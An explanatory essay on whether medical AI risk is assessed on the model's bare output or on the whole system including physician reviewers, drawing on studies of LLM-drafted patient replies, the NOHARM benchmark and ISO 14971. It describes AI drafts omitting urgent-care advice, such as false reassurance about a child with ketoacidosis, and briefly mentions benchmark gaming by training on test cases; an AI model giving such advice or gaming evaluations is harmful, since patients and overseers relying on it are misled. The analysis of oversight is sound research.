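# Should the risk of an AI model be assessed with its human reviewers included?

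## The model's output, the reviewer and what reaches the patient

Many AI systems produce advice or drafts that a person must check before anyone acts on them. Anyone assessing the risk of such a system must decide whether to assess the model's output alone or the result after a person has checked it. Checking can greatly reduce or increase the errors, because people correct some, miss others and make their own. Medicine is a good place to study this difference because researchers have spent decades measuring how clinicians respond to clinical decision support, which is software that gives them alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient.

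### A reply that a doctor must approve

Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have a patient portal, a website or app through which patients write to their doctors (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). Patients wrote 153% more of these messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). To help doctors keep up, Epic, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, now offers a large language model (software that generates text) that drafts a reply when a message arrives. The doctor sees the draft in the inbox along with the patient's message. Nothing goes to the patient until the doctor clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", edits the text and sends it.

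Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a test case about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment. The AI's draft reply gave general advice about stomach viruses. A doctor who opened that draft could correct it or send it.

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, here the draft's false reassurance. Harm is the injury itself, here the child getting worse at home while the family waits for a virus to pass. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be. These definitions follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, as set out by Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. In everyday speech people use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, and French has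 one word, *risque*, for both, as IEC (2013) notes in its vocabulary of technical terms.

Johner Institute also points out that wrong information injures people only indirectly, as one link in a chain of causes. A draft on a screen has not yet hurt anyone, which makes it harder to call the model harmful. Much of the disagreement about human review is over which link in the chain to measure.

An assessor who measures early in the chain looks at the bare output, which is the model's output judged as if somebody acted on it unchanged. In the sick child's case, that is the stomach-virus reply, sent word for word. An assessor who measures late in the chain looks at the whole system, meaning the model, its interface, the people who review its output and the conditions they work in. The reviewer, in this case the doctor, is the person whose job is to check the model's output before it takes effect.

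The conditions belong in that definition because they change what the reviewer can do. A doctor with four messages to answer has more time to check each draft than the same doctor with sixty. Some drafts also take longer to correct. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that messages about clinical interpretation took physicians the most time per message.

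The stomach-virus reply can reach the family only if the model drafts it wrongly and the doctor fails to catch the mistake. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) analyzes more than 200 recorded incidents and treats "AI failures" and "failures of human oversight" as separate routes to harm that can occur together. Hoffmann warns that policies aimed only at models could neglect failures of oversight.

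### Checking before and checking afterwards

The doctor who approves each reply reviews every output before it takes effect. Many organisations instead let the outputs go out and audit a sample later, or plan to move to doing so, and they call this human oversight too.

A pilot in Utah begins with doctors reviewing prescription renewals before they take effect and later moves to reviewing them afterwards. The state lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. Fortune (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a doctor reviews the first 250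 renewals in each category of medication and the company then samples 10% of later cases at random. In both accounts, a doctor can stop a bad renewal in the first stage, but in the second the patient may have taken the pills before anyone reviews the case, and under 10% sampling, 90% of cases are never reviewed.

Audits can expose patterns that case-by-case review misses. Hoffmann describes an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass. The testing company, ETS, ran voice-recognition software over the recordings to find people who had sat the test for someone else, and two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers, who took them one at a time, declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. Anyone who had looked at the decisions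 in bulk would have seen that something was badly wrong with the software, but Hoffmann concludes that nobody did.

An organisation can use an audit to measure how often its system fails and then repair the system, but the audit provides no protection against outputs already released.

### The harm rate after review

Three quantities describe what a reviewer does to the risk.

Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that would be harmful if somebody used them unchanged, which does not depend on the reviewers. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of those harmful outputs that reviewers let through. Let *i* be the rate of introduced errors, the share of sound outputs on which a reviewer makes a harmful decision. For example, a doctor introduces an error by deleting a correct instruction to go to the emergency department because it looks alarmist.

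Harmful replies then reach patients in two ways. A fraction *e* of drafts are harmful, and the reviewer misses a fraction *m* of these, which contributes *e·m*. The remaining fraction, 1 − *e*, are sound, and the reviewer spoils a fraction *i* of these. Adding the two gives the system's harm rate:

harm rate = *e·m* + (1 − *e*)·*i*

With no reviewer at all, every harmful draft goes through and nobody spoils a sound one, so *m* is 1, *i* is 0 and the harm rate is simply *e*. (The same holds for renewals that Doctronic's system issues without prior review, however many of them a doctor reads later.) Subtracting the reviewed rate from *e* shows what the reviewer is worth:

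reduction = *e*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *e*)·*i*

A reviewer lowers the risk only if *e*(1 − *m*), the share of all drafts that are harmful and that the reviewer corrects, is greater than (1 − *e*)·*i*, the share that are sound until the reviewer makes them harmful.

The condition is easy to meet for a poor model, but gets harder to meet as the model improves, because there are fewer harmful drafts to catch and more sound ones to spoil. Lowering one of the two error rates can also raise the other. A doctor who approves every draft has an *m* of 1 and an *i* of 0, which leaves the model's error rate unchanged. A doctor who rewrites every draft from scratch may remove nearly all the model's errors, but the replies will then have the doctor's own error rate.

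The identity leaves out severity, which is half of the definition of risk. A misspelt drug name and a missed case of ketoacidosis each count as one harmful output. A fuller assessment would calculate a separate harm rate for each grade of severity, with its own *e*, *m* and *i*, because a reviewer might catch serious errors more or less reliably than minor ones.

### How often the drafts were dangerous

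*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, gives a value for *e*. The researchers had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom. An oncologist edited the scenarios for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were willing to send them. Each oncologist handled 26 messages, so 56 scenarios got two assessments and 44 got one, for a total of 156.

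In 11 of the 156 assessments, or 7.1%, the oncologist judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm. In one, the oncologist saw a risk of death. The harmful drafts mostly got the urgency of the situation wrong or failed to convey it, and few had their medical facts wrong. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, said in its press release that the usual fault was not telling the patient to seek care immediately. This is a model omission, which means that the model fails to recommend something the patient needs.

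The 7.1% is a share of assessments, and two oncologists may have objected to the same draft, so the number of distinct drafts judged dangerous is between six and eleven out of 100. The figure also depends on how serious a risk must be to count. According to the press release, the oncologists called the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases, which leaves 17.9% that they did not call safe, two and a half times the figure for severe harm. These are also doctors' opinions about invented patients. No patient read the replies, and a real one might have ignored a bad reply or phoned the clinic anyway.

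The figure is also out of date. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages without knowing where the drafts came from. On a five-point scale of overall quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, while drafts from the hospital's own set-ups averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025. The raters also thought the newer drafts would need much less editing. *e* has probably fallen too, but the study did not establish clinical safety, and its quality scores cannot be converted into a value for *e*.

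Chen and colleagues' findings about the edited replies are in some ways more troubling than the 7.1%. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. The content of the edited replies was also much closer to the drafts than to what the oncologists wrote unaided. The doctors agreed with each other more when they started from a draft, with Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) rising from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the patient as well as its phrasing. They suspected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which other experiments have tested directly.

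However, much of the extra text was patient education, which doctors may have kept because it was good. Comparing lengths and topics cannot settle the matter, because we need *m* to know how many of the dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing.

### How often doctors missed the errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI drafts to edit and "send" in a simulated inbox. Four of the 18 drafts contained seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real or simulated outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI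 Generated Responses*, the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average, at least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician dealt with all four.

Medical Economics lists the errors as a misspelt medication name, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the case of the child with ketoacidosis. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis case, so there is no sign here that doctors reliably catch the most serious errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unchanged. Afterwards, 90% of the group said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use.

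This was a small study. Twenty doctors are enough to show that doctors commonly miss such errors, but four faulty drafts chosen by researchers cannot represent everything a model might get wrong. The patients were invented, so the physicians could not harm anyone or recall an earlier visit, which may have made them careless. On the other hand, they were taking part in a study about AI drafts, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made them more alert. Biro and colleagues suspected that the sound drafts in between had dulled the physicians' attention. If so, physicians could miss a larger share of a better model's errors. There is a separate body of evidence on this possibility.

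Other kinds of review catch a much larger share of errors. *For the record*, a review of studies on automated clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It does not give a miss rate, but if those percentages are shares of notes, the identity implies that *e·m* is at most 7.8% and *m* at most about 12%. A garbled word in a dictated note tends to look wrong on the page, whereas a missing instruction to go to hospital leaves nothing there to notice. The same review says that omissions may be especially hard to spot for this reason. No single miss rate therefore applies to every "doctor in the loop".

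### A worked example

The two studies can be combined in an example of 1,000 drafts. At an *e* of 7.1%, 71 of them are risky. If doctors miss two thirds of these, they let about 47 through and catch the other 24.

Neither study gives a value for *i*. Biro and colleagues reported results for the four flawed drafts, but not whether anyone introduced errors into the fourteen sound ones. If we assume, for illustration, that doctors introduce a harmful error into 1% of sound drafts, that adds about 9.

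| Per 1,000 drafts | Patient gets a sound reply | Patient gets a risky reply |
|---|---|---|
| 71 risky drafts | 24 (corrected) | 47 (missed) |
| 929 sound drafts | 920 (left sound) | 9 (introduced) |

The total is about 57 risky replies (47.3 plus 9.3), compared with 71 without a reviewer, so the doctors' work removed a fifth of the risk. An assessor who assumed that required approval catches every risky reply would have put the total at zero.

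Whether review lowers or raises the risk to patients depends on *i*, which neither study measured and which this example sets at a hypothetical 1%. The doctors here fix about 24 risky drafts, so they break even if they make 24 of the 929 sound ones risky, which is an *i* of roughly 2.5%. If a better model had an *e* of 1% and the doctors' error rates stayed the same, 10 drafts in 1,000 would be risky. The doctors would fix three of those but make about ten of the 990 sound drafts risky, so patients would receive about 17 risky replies, compared with 10 from the model alone. Nobody has shown that doctors behave like this with good drafts, and their error rates might well change with the model.

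All of this is an illustration, not an estimate for any real clinic. To multiply *e* by *m* properly, both must be measured on the same outputs, but the two studies used different messages and errors. One looked at GPT-4's own mistakes about cancer patients, and the other used four selected mistakes in primary care. The oncologists' threshold was severe harm, which a misspelt drug name might not reach. Specialists reading about their own field may also miss more or fewer errors than the primary care physicians did.

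Real inboxes also differ from both simulations because clinicians ignore most of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts, and Hu and colleagues put average use in the pilots they reviewed at no more than 20%. The 1,000 drafts in the example are therefore best read as 1,000 that a doctor chose to start from, which are probably better than average if doctors can tell good drafts from bad ones.

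*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in live pilots, clinicians who used a draft nearly always needed to edit it before sending. This is weak evidence that the check works, because a doctor can shorten the greeting and soften the tone but still miss a clinical error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that, after five months, the reviewing physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. This is weak evidence too, because agreement would be high whether the recommendations were good or the physicians were approving them without much scrutiny. To tell which, somebody has to find out independently which recommendations were wrong.

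### Three views

ISO (2019), the source of the definitions of hazard and risk, asks manufacturers to control the risks they identify and monitor whether the controls work. A doctor's approval is a control in this sense, but people disagree about how effective an assessor may assume it to be.

The first view is that an assessor should judge the model's output alone and report *e*, ignoring human review. The second is that the assessor should judge the whole system and report *e·m* + (1 − *e*)·*i*, because that is the rate at which harmful replies reach patients. The third is that the assessor should start from *e* and credit human review only with the reduction it has been shown to achieve in the reviewers' actual working conditions.

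## The case for judging the model's output alone

An assessor who takes the first view reports *e*, the harm rate of the model's output before a doctor reviews it. That seems odd for a tool like Epic's, where no draft reaches a patient until a doctor sends it. The reasons for leaving the doctor out are easier to see from the position of the company that makes the underlying model.

### A model without a fixed reviewer

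Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast software that developers build for one job, often alongside the customer, with general-purpose models, which other companies adapt to uses the developer may be unable to foresee. The same model can write children's stories and draft legal documents. OpenAI did not build GPT-4 to write to cancer patients, but a hospital could use it for that, and an oncologist there may read every word it produces. Elsewhere, a patient may type the same symptoms into a chatbot with nobody checking the answer. A developer who assumed that an oncologist would review the output would have assessed only the first of these two uses.

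European rules also focus on the model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers can comply, and its safety chapter covers models, not the systems built on them. Providers should consider a model's surroundings "as reasonably foreseeable", but the relevant clause lists only system architecture, other software and computing resources, not human reviewers. The chapter deals only with systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread on a very large scale, so it sets no standard for a bad reply to one patient.

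Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that if a model's risks depend on how people use it, testing it in isolation cannot reveal concrete harms, and regulators should usually regulate the uses. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code's drafters also pointed to unknown uses when they explained why downstream companies should answer for applications that infringe human rights. A developer who does not know the reviewer should not assume a good one, but that does not make a score obtained without a reviewer an accurate measure of the risk in any particular clinic.

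The argument also applies only to companies that cannot know who will check the model's output, as OpenAI cannot with GPT-4. Epic knows who checks its drafts because its software makes the doctor press a button, so neither Epic nor a hospital that buys the tool can cite the lack of a fixed reviewer as a reason to leave the reviewer out.

### Tests that keep up with new models

Chen and colleagues needed six oncologists to assess one model's drafts, and newer models have since overtaken that model. Researchers can repeat a test of outputs alone whenever a new model appears. ARISE, a group of Stanford and Harvard researchers, runs a public leaderboard this way for its medical benchmark, NOHARM. A developer gives ARISE access to its model, software sends the model standard cases and prompts, and people check the results before publication.

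The July 2026 version of the benchmark paper *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 language models and four clinical products. Its trial gave physicians only one assistant, GPT-5.4, and the paper already shows answers from GPT-5.5. Anyone who waits for a trial with human reviewers will often be judging an outdated model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also lets providers use automated evaluations for the lighter checks they run between full assessments, at set points such as a given amount of training compute. Assembling a panel of doctors for each of these checks would be impractical.

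Output tests also make models easier to compare. If two models answer the same cases under the same conditions, a difference in their scores comes at least partly from the models. In a trial with reviewers, the difference might instead come from the doctors, their workload or the layout of the screen.

Wang and colleagues are less confident that anyone can evaluate general-purpose models reliably, because results change with the prompt and with any later training. NOHARM partly supports this. A prompt asking for complete advice improved the scores of the general models but worsened those of the clinical products. All the models also did worse when Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice. The tests are repeatable, but they measure a model in a particular set-up, and a hospital that writes its own prompt has a slightly different set-up.

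### What the developer has reason to fix

Patients also receive the model's output uncorrected when review fails. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, many of the physicians sent flawed drafts unchanged, so review made no difference to those replies. An assessor who knows only the error rate after review cannot tell how high it would be when the reviewer is rushed or away.

Including reviewers in the assessment could also encourage developers to assume better reviewers, since that is much easier than building a better model. Suppose a hospital will accept harmful replies in no more than 1% of cases, and a developer's model has an *e* of 7.1%. If the developer may assume that doctors miss only a tenth of the bad drafts, the estimated rate falls to 0.7% and the product passes without any change to the model. If doctors actually miss two thirds, the true rate is 4.7%, even before counting any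 errors they introduce.

The rules for medical devices can strengthen or weaken this incentive. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, a manufacturer must reduce a risk far enough to meet the criteria in its own plan, according to *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* from BSI, the British standards body. A manufacturer that makes a generous assumption about its reviewers could therefore stop reducing the risk early. European device law is stricter. It requires manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible, even one that the ISO standard would let them accept, according to *Risk Management for MDR* from NAMSA, a consultancy for device makers. A manufacturer under that law would still have to improve the model if it could.

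Public scores give developers something to compete over. In October 2026 the medical software company Doximity announced its NOHARM result in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, a post by its chief medical officer (Phull, 2026). A company can raise its score without making its product safer, for instance by training on the test cases. For this reason, Wu and colleagues keep 70% of the cases private. When they trained two models to memorise the public cases, both did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed that pattern.

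### Removing the hazard by design

Safety engineers have long preferred removing a hazard to asking people to avoid it. ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in that order, and BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains the ranking with examples.

The manufacturer first tries to make the design inherently safe, so that the dangerous situation cannot arise, for example by enclosing live electrical parts so that nobody can touch them. Where that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as a lead screen against radiation or an alarm that calls someone to act. If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer gives users safety information (warnings, instructions and training). ISO's (2025) draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices leaves these requirements unchanged, so the same order applies to AI products that count as medical devices.

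A doctor's approval does not belong entirely to one of these classes. Software that blocks a reply until the doctor clicks to approve it is a dependable protective measure. But the click protects the patient only if the doctor reads the draft and notices any errors, which the software cannot enforce. That part of the safeguard is much more like an instruction to be careful. Under the ISO order of priority, a developer who can train the model to tell patients when to seek urgent care should do that before relying on doctors to add the advice.

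The order of controls in ISO 14971 supports fixing the model first, but it is a poor argument for reporting only *e*. Nobody knows how to make a language model that never leaves out something important, so a developer will soon need the other controls, which the standard permits. The manufacturer must verify that each control works, check that the controls create no new risks, and then estimate the risk that remains. That estimate includes human review if the manufacturer has shown that it works.

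Cullen O'Keefe, who writes a newsletter on AI and law, made a related argument in May 2024 in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*. The earlier piece grants that studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed medical advice. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it, and that choosing well takes skill. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either kind are unhelpful.

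This gives the first view limited support. If a developer tries to stop a model from leaving out urgent advice, somebody has to test the model itself to find out whether the fix worked, because a reviewer who quietly adds the missing advice would hide the model's omissions. But O'Keefe's objection to blanket statements applies equally to an assessor who insists on looking only at the model.

### How NOHARM measures harmful advice

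NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) shows how much work it takes to test a model's output alone carefully. Wu and colleagues began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist about a patient and the specialist answered from the patient's records. Three physicians sampled these and selected 149 that were detailed enough and clinically important, then altered them so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists from different institutions reviewed the cases and the recommended answers, made small changes to 61% of them, and kept a case only if every specialist approved it. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

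For each case, the specialists also chose ten changes to the description, such as an extra item of medical history, that did not affect the right advice. The resulting 1,000 variants bring the benchmark to 1,100 tasks.

The researchers then asked eight language models for good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, and got 17,278 recommendations. A physician, with help from two of the models, merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 options, about 42 per case. An option might be to order a particular blood test, start a drug at a stated dose or send the patient to the emergency department.

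Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A model made an error if it omitted an option rated 7 or more, meaning a doctor should do it, or recommended one rated 3 or less, meaning a doctor should not. Options rated 4 to 6 were matters of judgment and carried no harm rating. Omitting a 9 or recommending a 1 counted as a severe error if all three physicians agreed that it was severe, and as a moderate error otherwise.

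Language models grade the answers. One picks out the actions in the tested model's free-text plan and matches them to the rated options, and another checks the matches. Agreement between the language models and physicians (a kappa of 0.80) was about as high as agreement among the physicians (0.78).

One case is about a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, talking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the graders found no errors in this advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

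The main comparison covers 20 language models and the four clinical products, which search medical references before they answer. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. The clinical products had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions by the model, which were also the problem in most of the dangerous drafts that Chen and colleagues found.

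Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. All of that potential harm comes from leaving out needed care, since this adviser cannot recommend anything dangerous. The worst model's rate was about two thirds as high, and the best model's was less than a tenth as high. Even the worst model's advice may therefore help a patient who would otherwise get no care, though perhaps not one whose doctor already knew what to do.

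### The reader that the score assumes

To score the potential harm from these omissions, Wu and colleagues had to make an assumption about how the reader would use the advice. They assumed the reader would treat the model's answer as a complete consultation, follow it as written, and add nothing. They acknowledge this, and suggest that some of the "errors" may be less the fault of the models than of a clinician who would follow a plan so blindly.

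The assumption matters little when a model recommends a dangerous drug, because the danger is visible in the output. It matters a great deal for omissions, because the same omission can be harmless in one clinic and dangerous in another. Suppose a model leaves out a blood test that the doctor would have ordered anyway. The patient gets the test, but the model still loses points. If the doctor instead takes the omission as a sign that no test is needed, the patient goes without it, and the score was right.

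The markers often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it, which raises the error rates. Requiring all three physicians to agree before an error counts as severe lowers them. Wu and colleagues sensibly warn against reading the percentages as rates of injury in real clinics. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

### Is the bare output a worst case?

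If reviewers can only remove errors, patients can never do worse than they would with the model's output alone, so an assessor who reports *e* at least errs on the side of caution. *e* is still a worst case when reviewers also introduce errors, but only if they correct at least as many outputs as they spoil.

Suppose that reviewers miss two thirds of a model's harmful answers, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did. For the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers in NOHARM, 2.9%, the unreviewed output stops being a worst case once reviewers make more than about 1% of the sound answers harmful. For the model with a rate of 24.6%, they would have to make nearly 11% of them harmful. The unreviewed output is therefore least dependable as an upper bound on risk for the best models, which are the ones a hospital should buy.

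These break-even points combine figures from different studies and say nothing about how often real reviewers cross them. Still, an *i* of exactly zero is hard to believe, given that the physicians in the NOHARM trial often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had shown them. (They were writing their own plans rather than approving the AI's, so the trial does not supply a value for *i*.)

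The bound can also fail when the reviewer changes nothing. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, imagine an AI tool that examines a patient with chest discomfort and reports the most likely cause, acid reflux. The tool's own probability for reflux is 52%. It also assigns a combined 30% to three dangerous causes (a heart attack or similar blockage, a clot in the lung, and a tear in the aorta) but does not report this. A test that checks whether the tool picked the most likely diagnosis would mark the answer correct. Someone who treats "reflux" as established might send the patient home.

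In their invented figures, a patient who really has reflux has a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. This patient's cause is uncertain, and weighting the risk of each possible cause by its probability gives a risk of about 5.6%. The harm comes from what the next person does with a correct label, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

A defender could answer that this is a bad test of the output, and that a better one would score the consequences of acting on it. NOHARM partly does this by rating actions instead of diagnoses, so a plan that skipped an essential heart test would lose points. But a tool that produces only a label, such as "reflux", does not say what to do next. The tester has to decide whether the label leads to a discharge, a further test or a refused insurance claim, which requires assumptions about the whole system.

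### What defenders can still claim

Measuring the model's output alone still gives an upper limit on the harm from the model's own mistakes, provided the test counts those mistakes properly. The harm that reaches patients because reviewers miss a harmful output is *e·m*, which cannot exceed *e* because *m* is at most 1. Defenders can then argue that errors introduced by reviewers, *i*, should be measured separately, and that anyone who wants a cautious total should report *e* + *i*.

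This reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up the idea that testing the model is enough, because measuring *i* requires watching people work. Reviewers also aren't always solely responsible for the errors they introduce. A doctor might delete a correct warning because the model buried it in a long paragraph or worded it strangely, and two models with the same *e* could lead to such mistakes at different rates.

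Defenders can also present the score as one part of a larger assessment. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) takes this position on robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. It argues that auditors should use evidence about the model but interpret it within the deployed system, because failures can also start in the data, the other software or the way people work. Even *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which argues that safety emerges from a whole system and cannot be inferred from its components, accepts that the model's properties can be tested. A hospital can know *e*, unlike *m* or *i*, before any doctor has used the tool.

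The hospital may also need *e* to decide how much review to arrange. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes rating the risk of an AI system first and then choosing the form of oversight to match. People would take part in the decisions of riskier systems, but only monitor low-risk ones and step in when something goes wrong. That procedure makes sense only if the first rating leaves the reviewer out. Otherwise a dangerous model with a diligent reviewer would get a low rating, which would justify lighter oversight, and the hospital would remove the reviewer who had made the model look safe.

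## The case for judging the whole system

An assessor who judges the whole system reports how often harmful replies reach patients after review. Supporters of this view accept that a test of the bare output measures something real, but they object that it doesn't show what a hospital wants to know, which is what will happen to its patients. That depends on who reads the output, what they use it for and what other checks are in place.

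### The same text can be harmless or dangerous

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, the essay O'Keefe was answering. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails somebody a link to a malicious web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as many honest emails do. The harmful content is on the web page, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by examining a model alone. One exception is child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

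The essay is mainly about misuse, though, and a doctor who approves a bad draft isn't misusing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They say that the essay doesn't cover overreliance on flawed medical advice, and that studying models makes sense for that problem.

Medical advice differs from the phishing email, which is harmful because of a fact that the model lacks. When a parent describes the symptoms of a child's ketoacidosis, a specialist who reads the message and the draft together can see that the draft is dangerous. NOHARM's specialists could likewise rate actions as harmful because each action belonged to a described patient. In medicine, then, the essay provides weaker support for judging the whole system than its title suggests.

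Still, a description of symptoms leaves out much of what makes advice safe for a particular person. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. They then had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. When o3 had no information about the user, it rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user (somebody with several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness), it rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding details to the question did not close the gap, whether they were the details users said they would share or those professionals thought most relevant.

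This study was exploratory. The researchers did not check the AI rater against a large set of expert ratings, and the users were invented. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) objects that such studies show context matters in principle but do not show how safe the advice is for real users.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who work on cars, aircraft and medical equipment have long assessed products in the setting where people use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They call it "upstream" safety when developers of general-purpose models test a model's abilities and safeguards without a particular use in mind.

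The same humanoid robot can need different controls in different workplaces. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mainly endangers the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Neither employer could work out which control to install from a single safety score for the robot.

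Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. In some upstream tests, tens of percent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues say that this rate looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

Under this proposal, developers would still test models. Their tests could produce a list of the ways a model tends to go wrong, and the people deploying it could work out what each would lead to in their own setting. Engineers already have a method for this, called HAZOP, in which they examine a process and ask what would follow from an "omission" (something needed doesn't arrive), a "commission" (something unwanted arrives) and other deviations.

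Suppose a developer's tests show that a model often leaves out advice to seek urgent care. The omission may do little damage at a clinic where a nurse reads every incoming message for emergencies and phones those patients, but it is much more dangerous at one where the model's draft goes straight to a single doctor at the end of a long shift. The developer's test is useful to both clinics, but it doesn't measure this difference in risk.

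### Which parts of the system researchers measure

Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 that evaluators should study a model's capability, then how people interact with it, and then its effects on society. For misinformation, that would mean measuring how often a model states falsehoods, whether its users come to believe them, and whether the falsehoods spread. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of the existing evaluations they found dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with effects on society.

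A later review, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance in research on AI ethics. It collected 791 measures from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between users and the output, with some measures counted in more than one category. The last figure slightly overstates how much the field studies interaction, because 81 of those 201 measures concerned trust, which researchers often measure by asking users how they feel. Few measures covered a full system, and most of those were about sustainability, such as total energy use.

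Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Their review covers computing papers, collected up to early 2024, on principles such as fairness and privacy, so it doesn't show how often medical researchers test AI with doctors. But it suggests that a component's good score is weak evidence about harm until someone has checked how the score and the harm are connected.

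Some harms also build up over repeated use, so no test of single outputs can find them. If good drafts make a doctor less attentive, as Biro and colleagues suspected, each draft would still pass a test of the output alone. A person who talks to a chatbot every day may come to depend on it even though each reply is harmless. To detect either problem, researchers have to follow people over many sessions and record what they do.

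### What medical device regulators ask for

In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the US FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA endorsed testing people and AI together. The seventh of its ten principles applies where a model has a "human in the loop". There, the regulators ask manufacturers to focus on how well the person and the AI perform as a team, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation".

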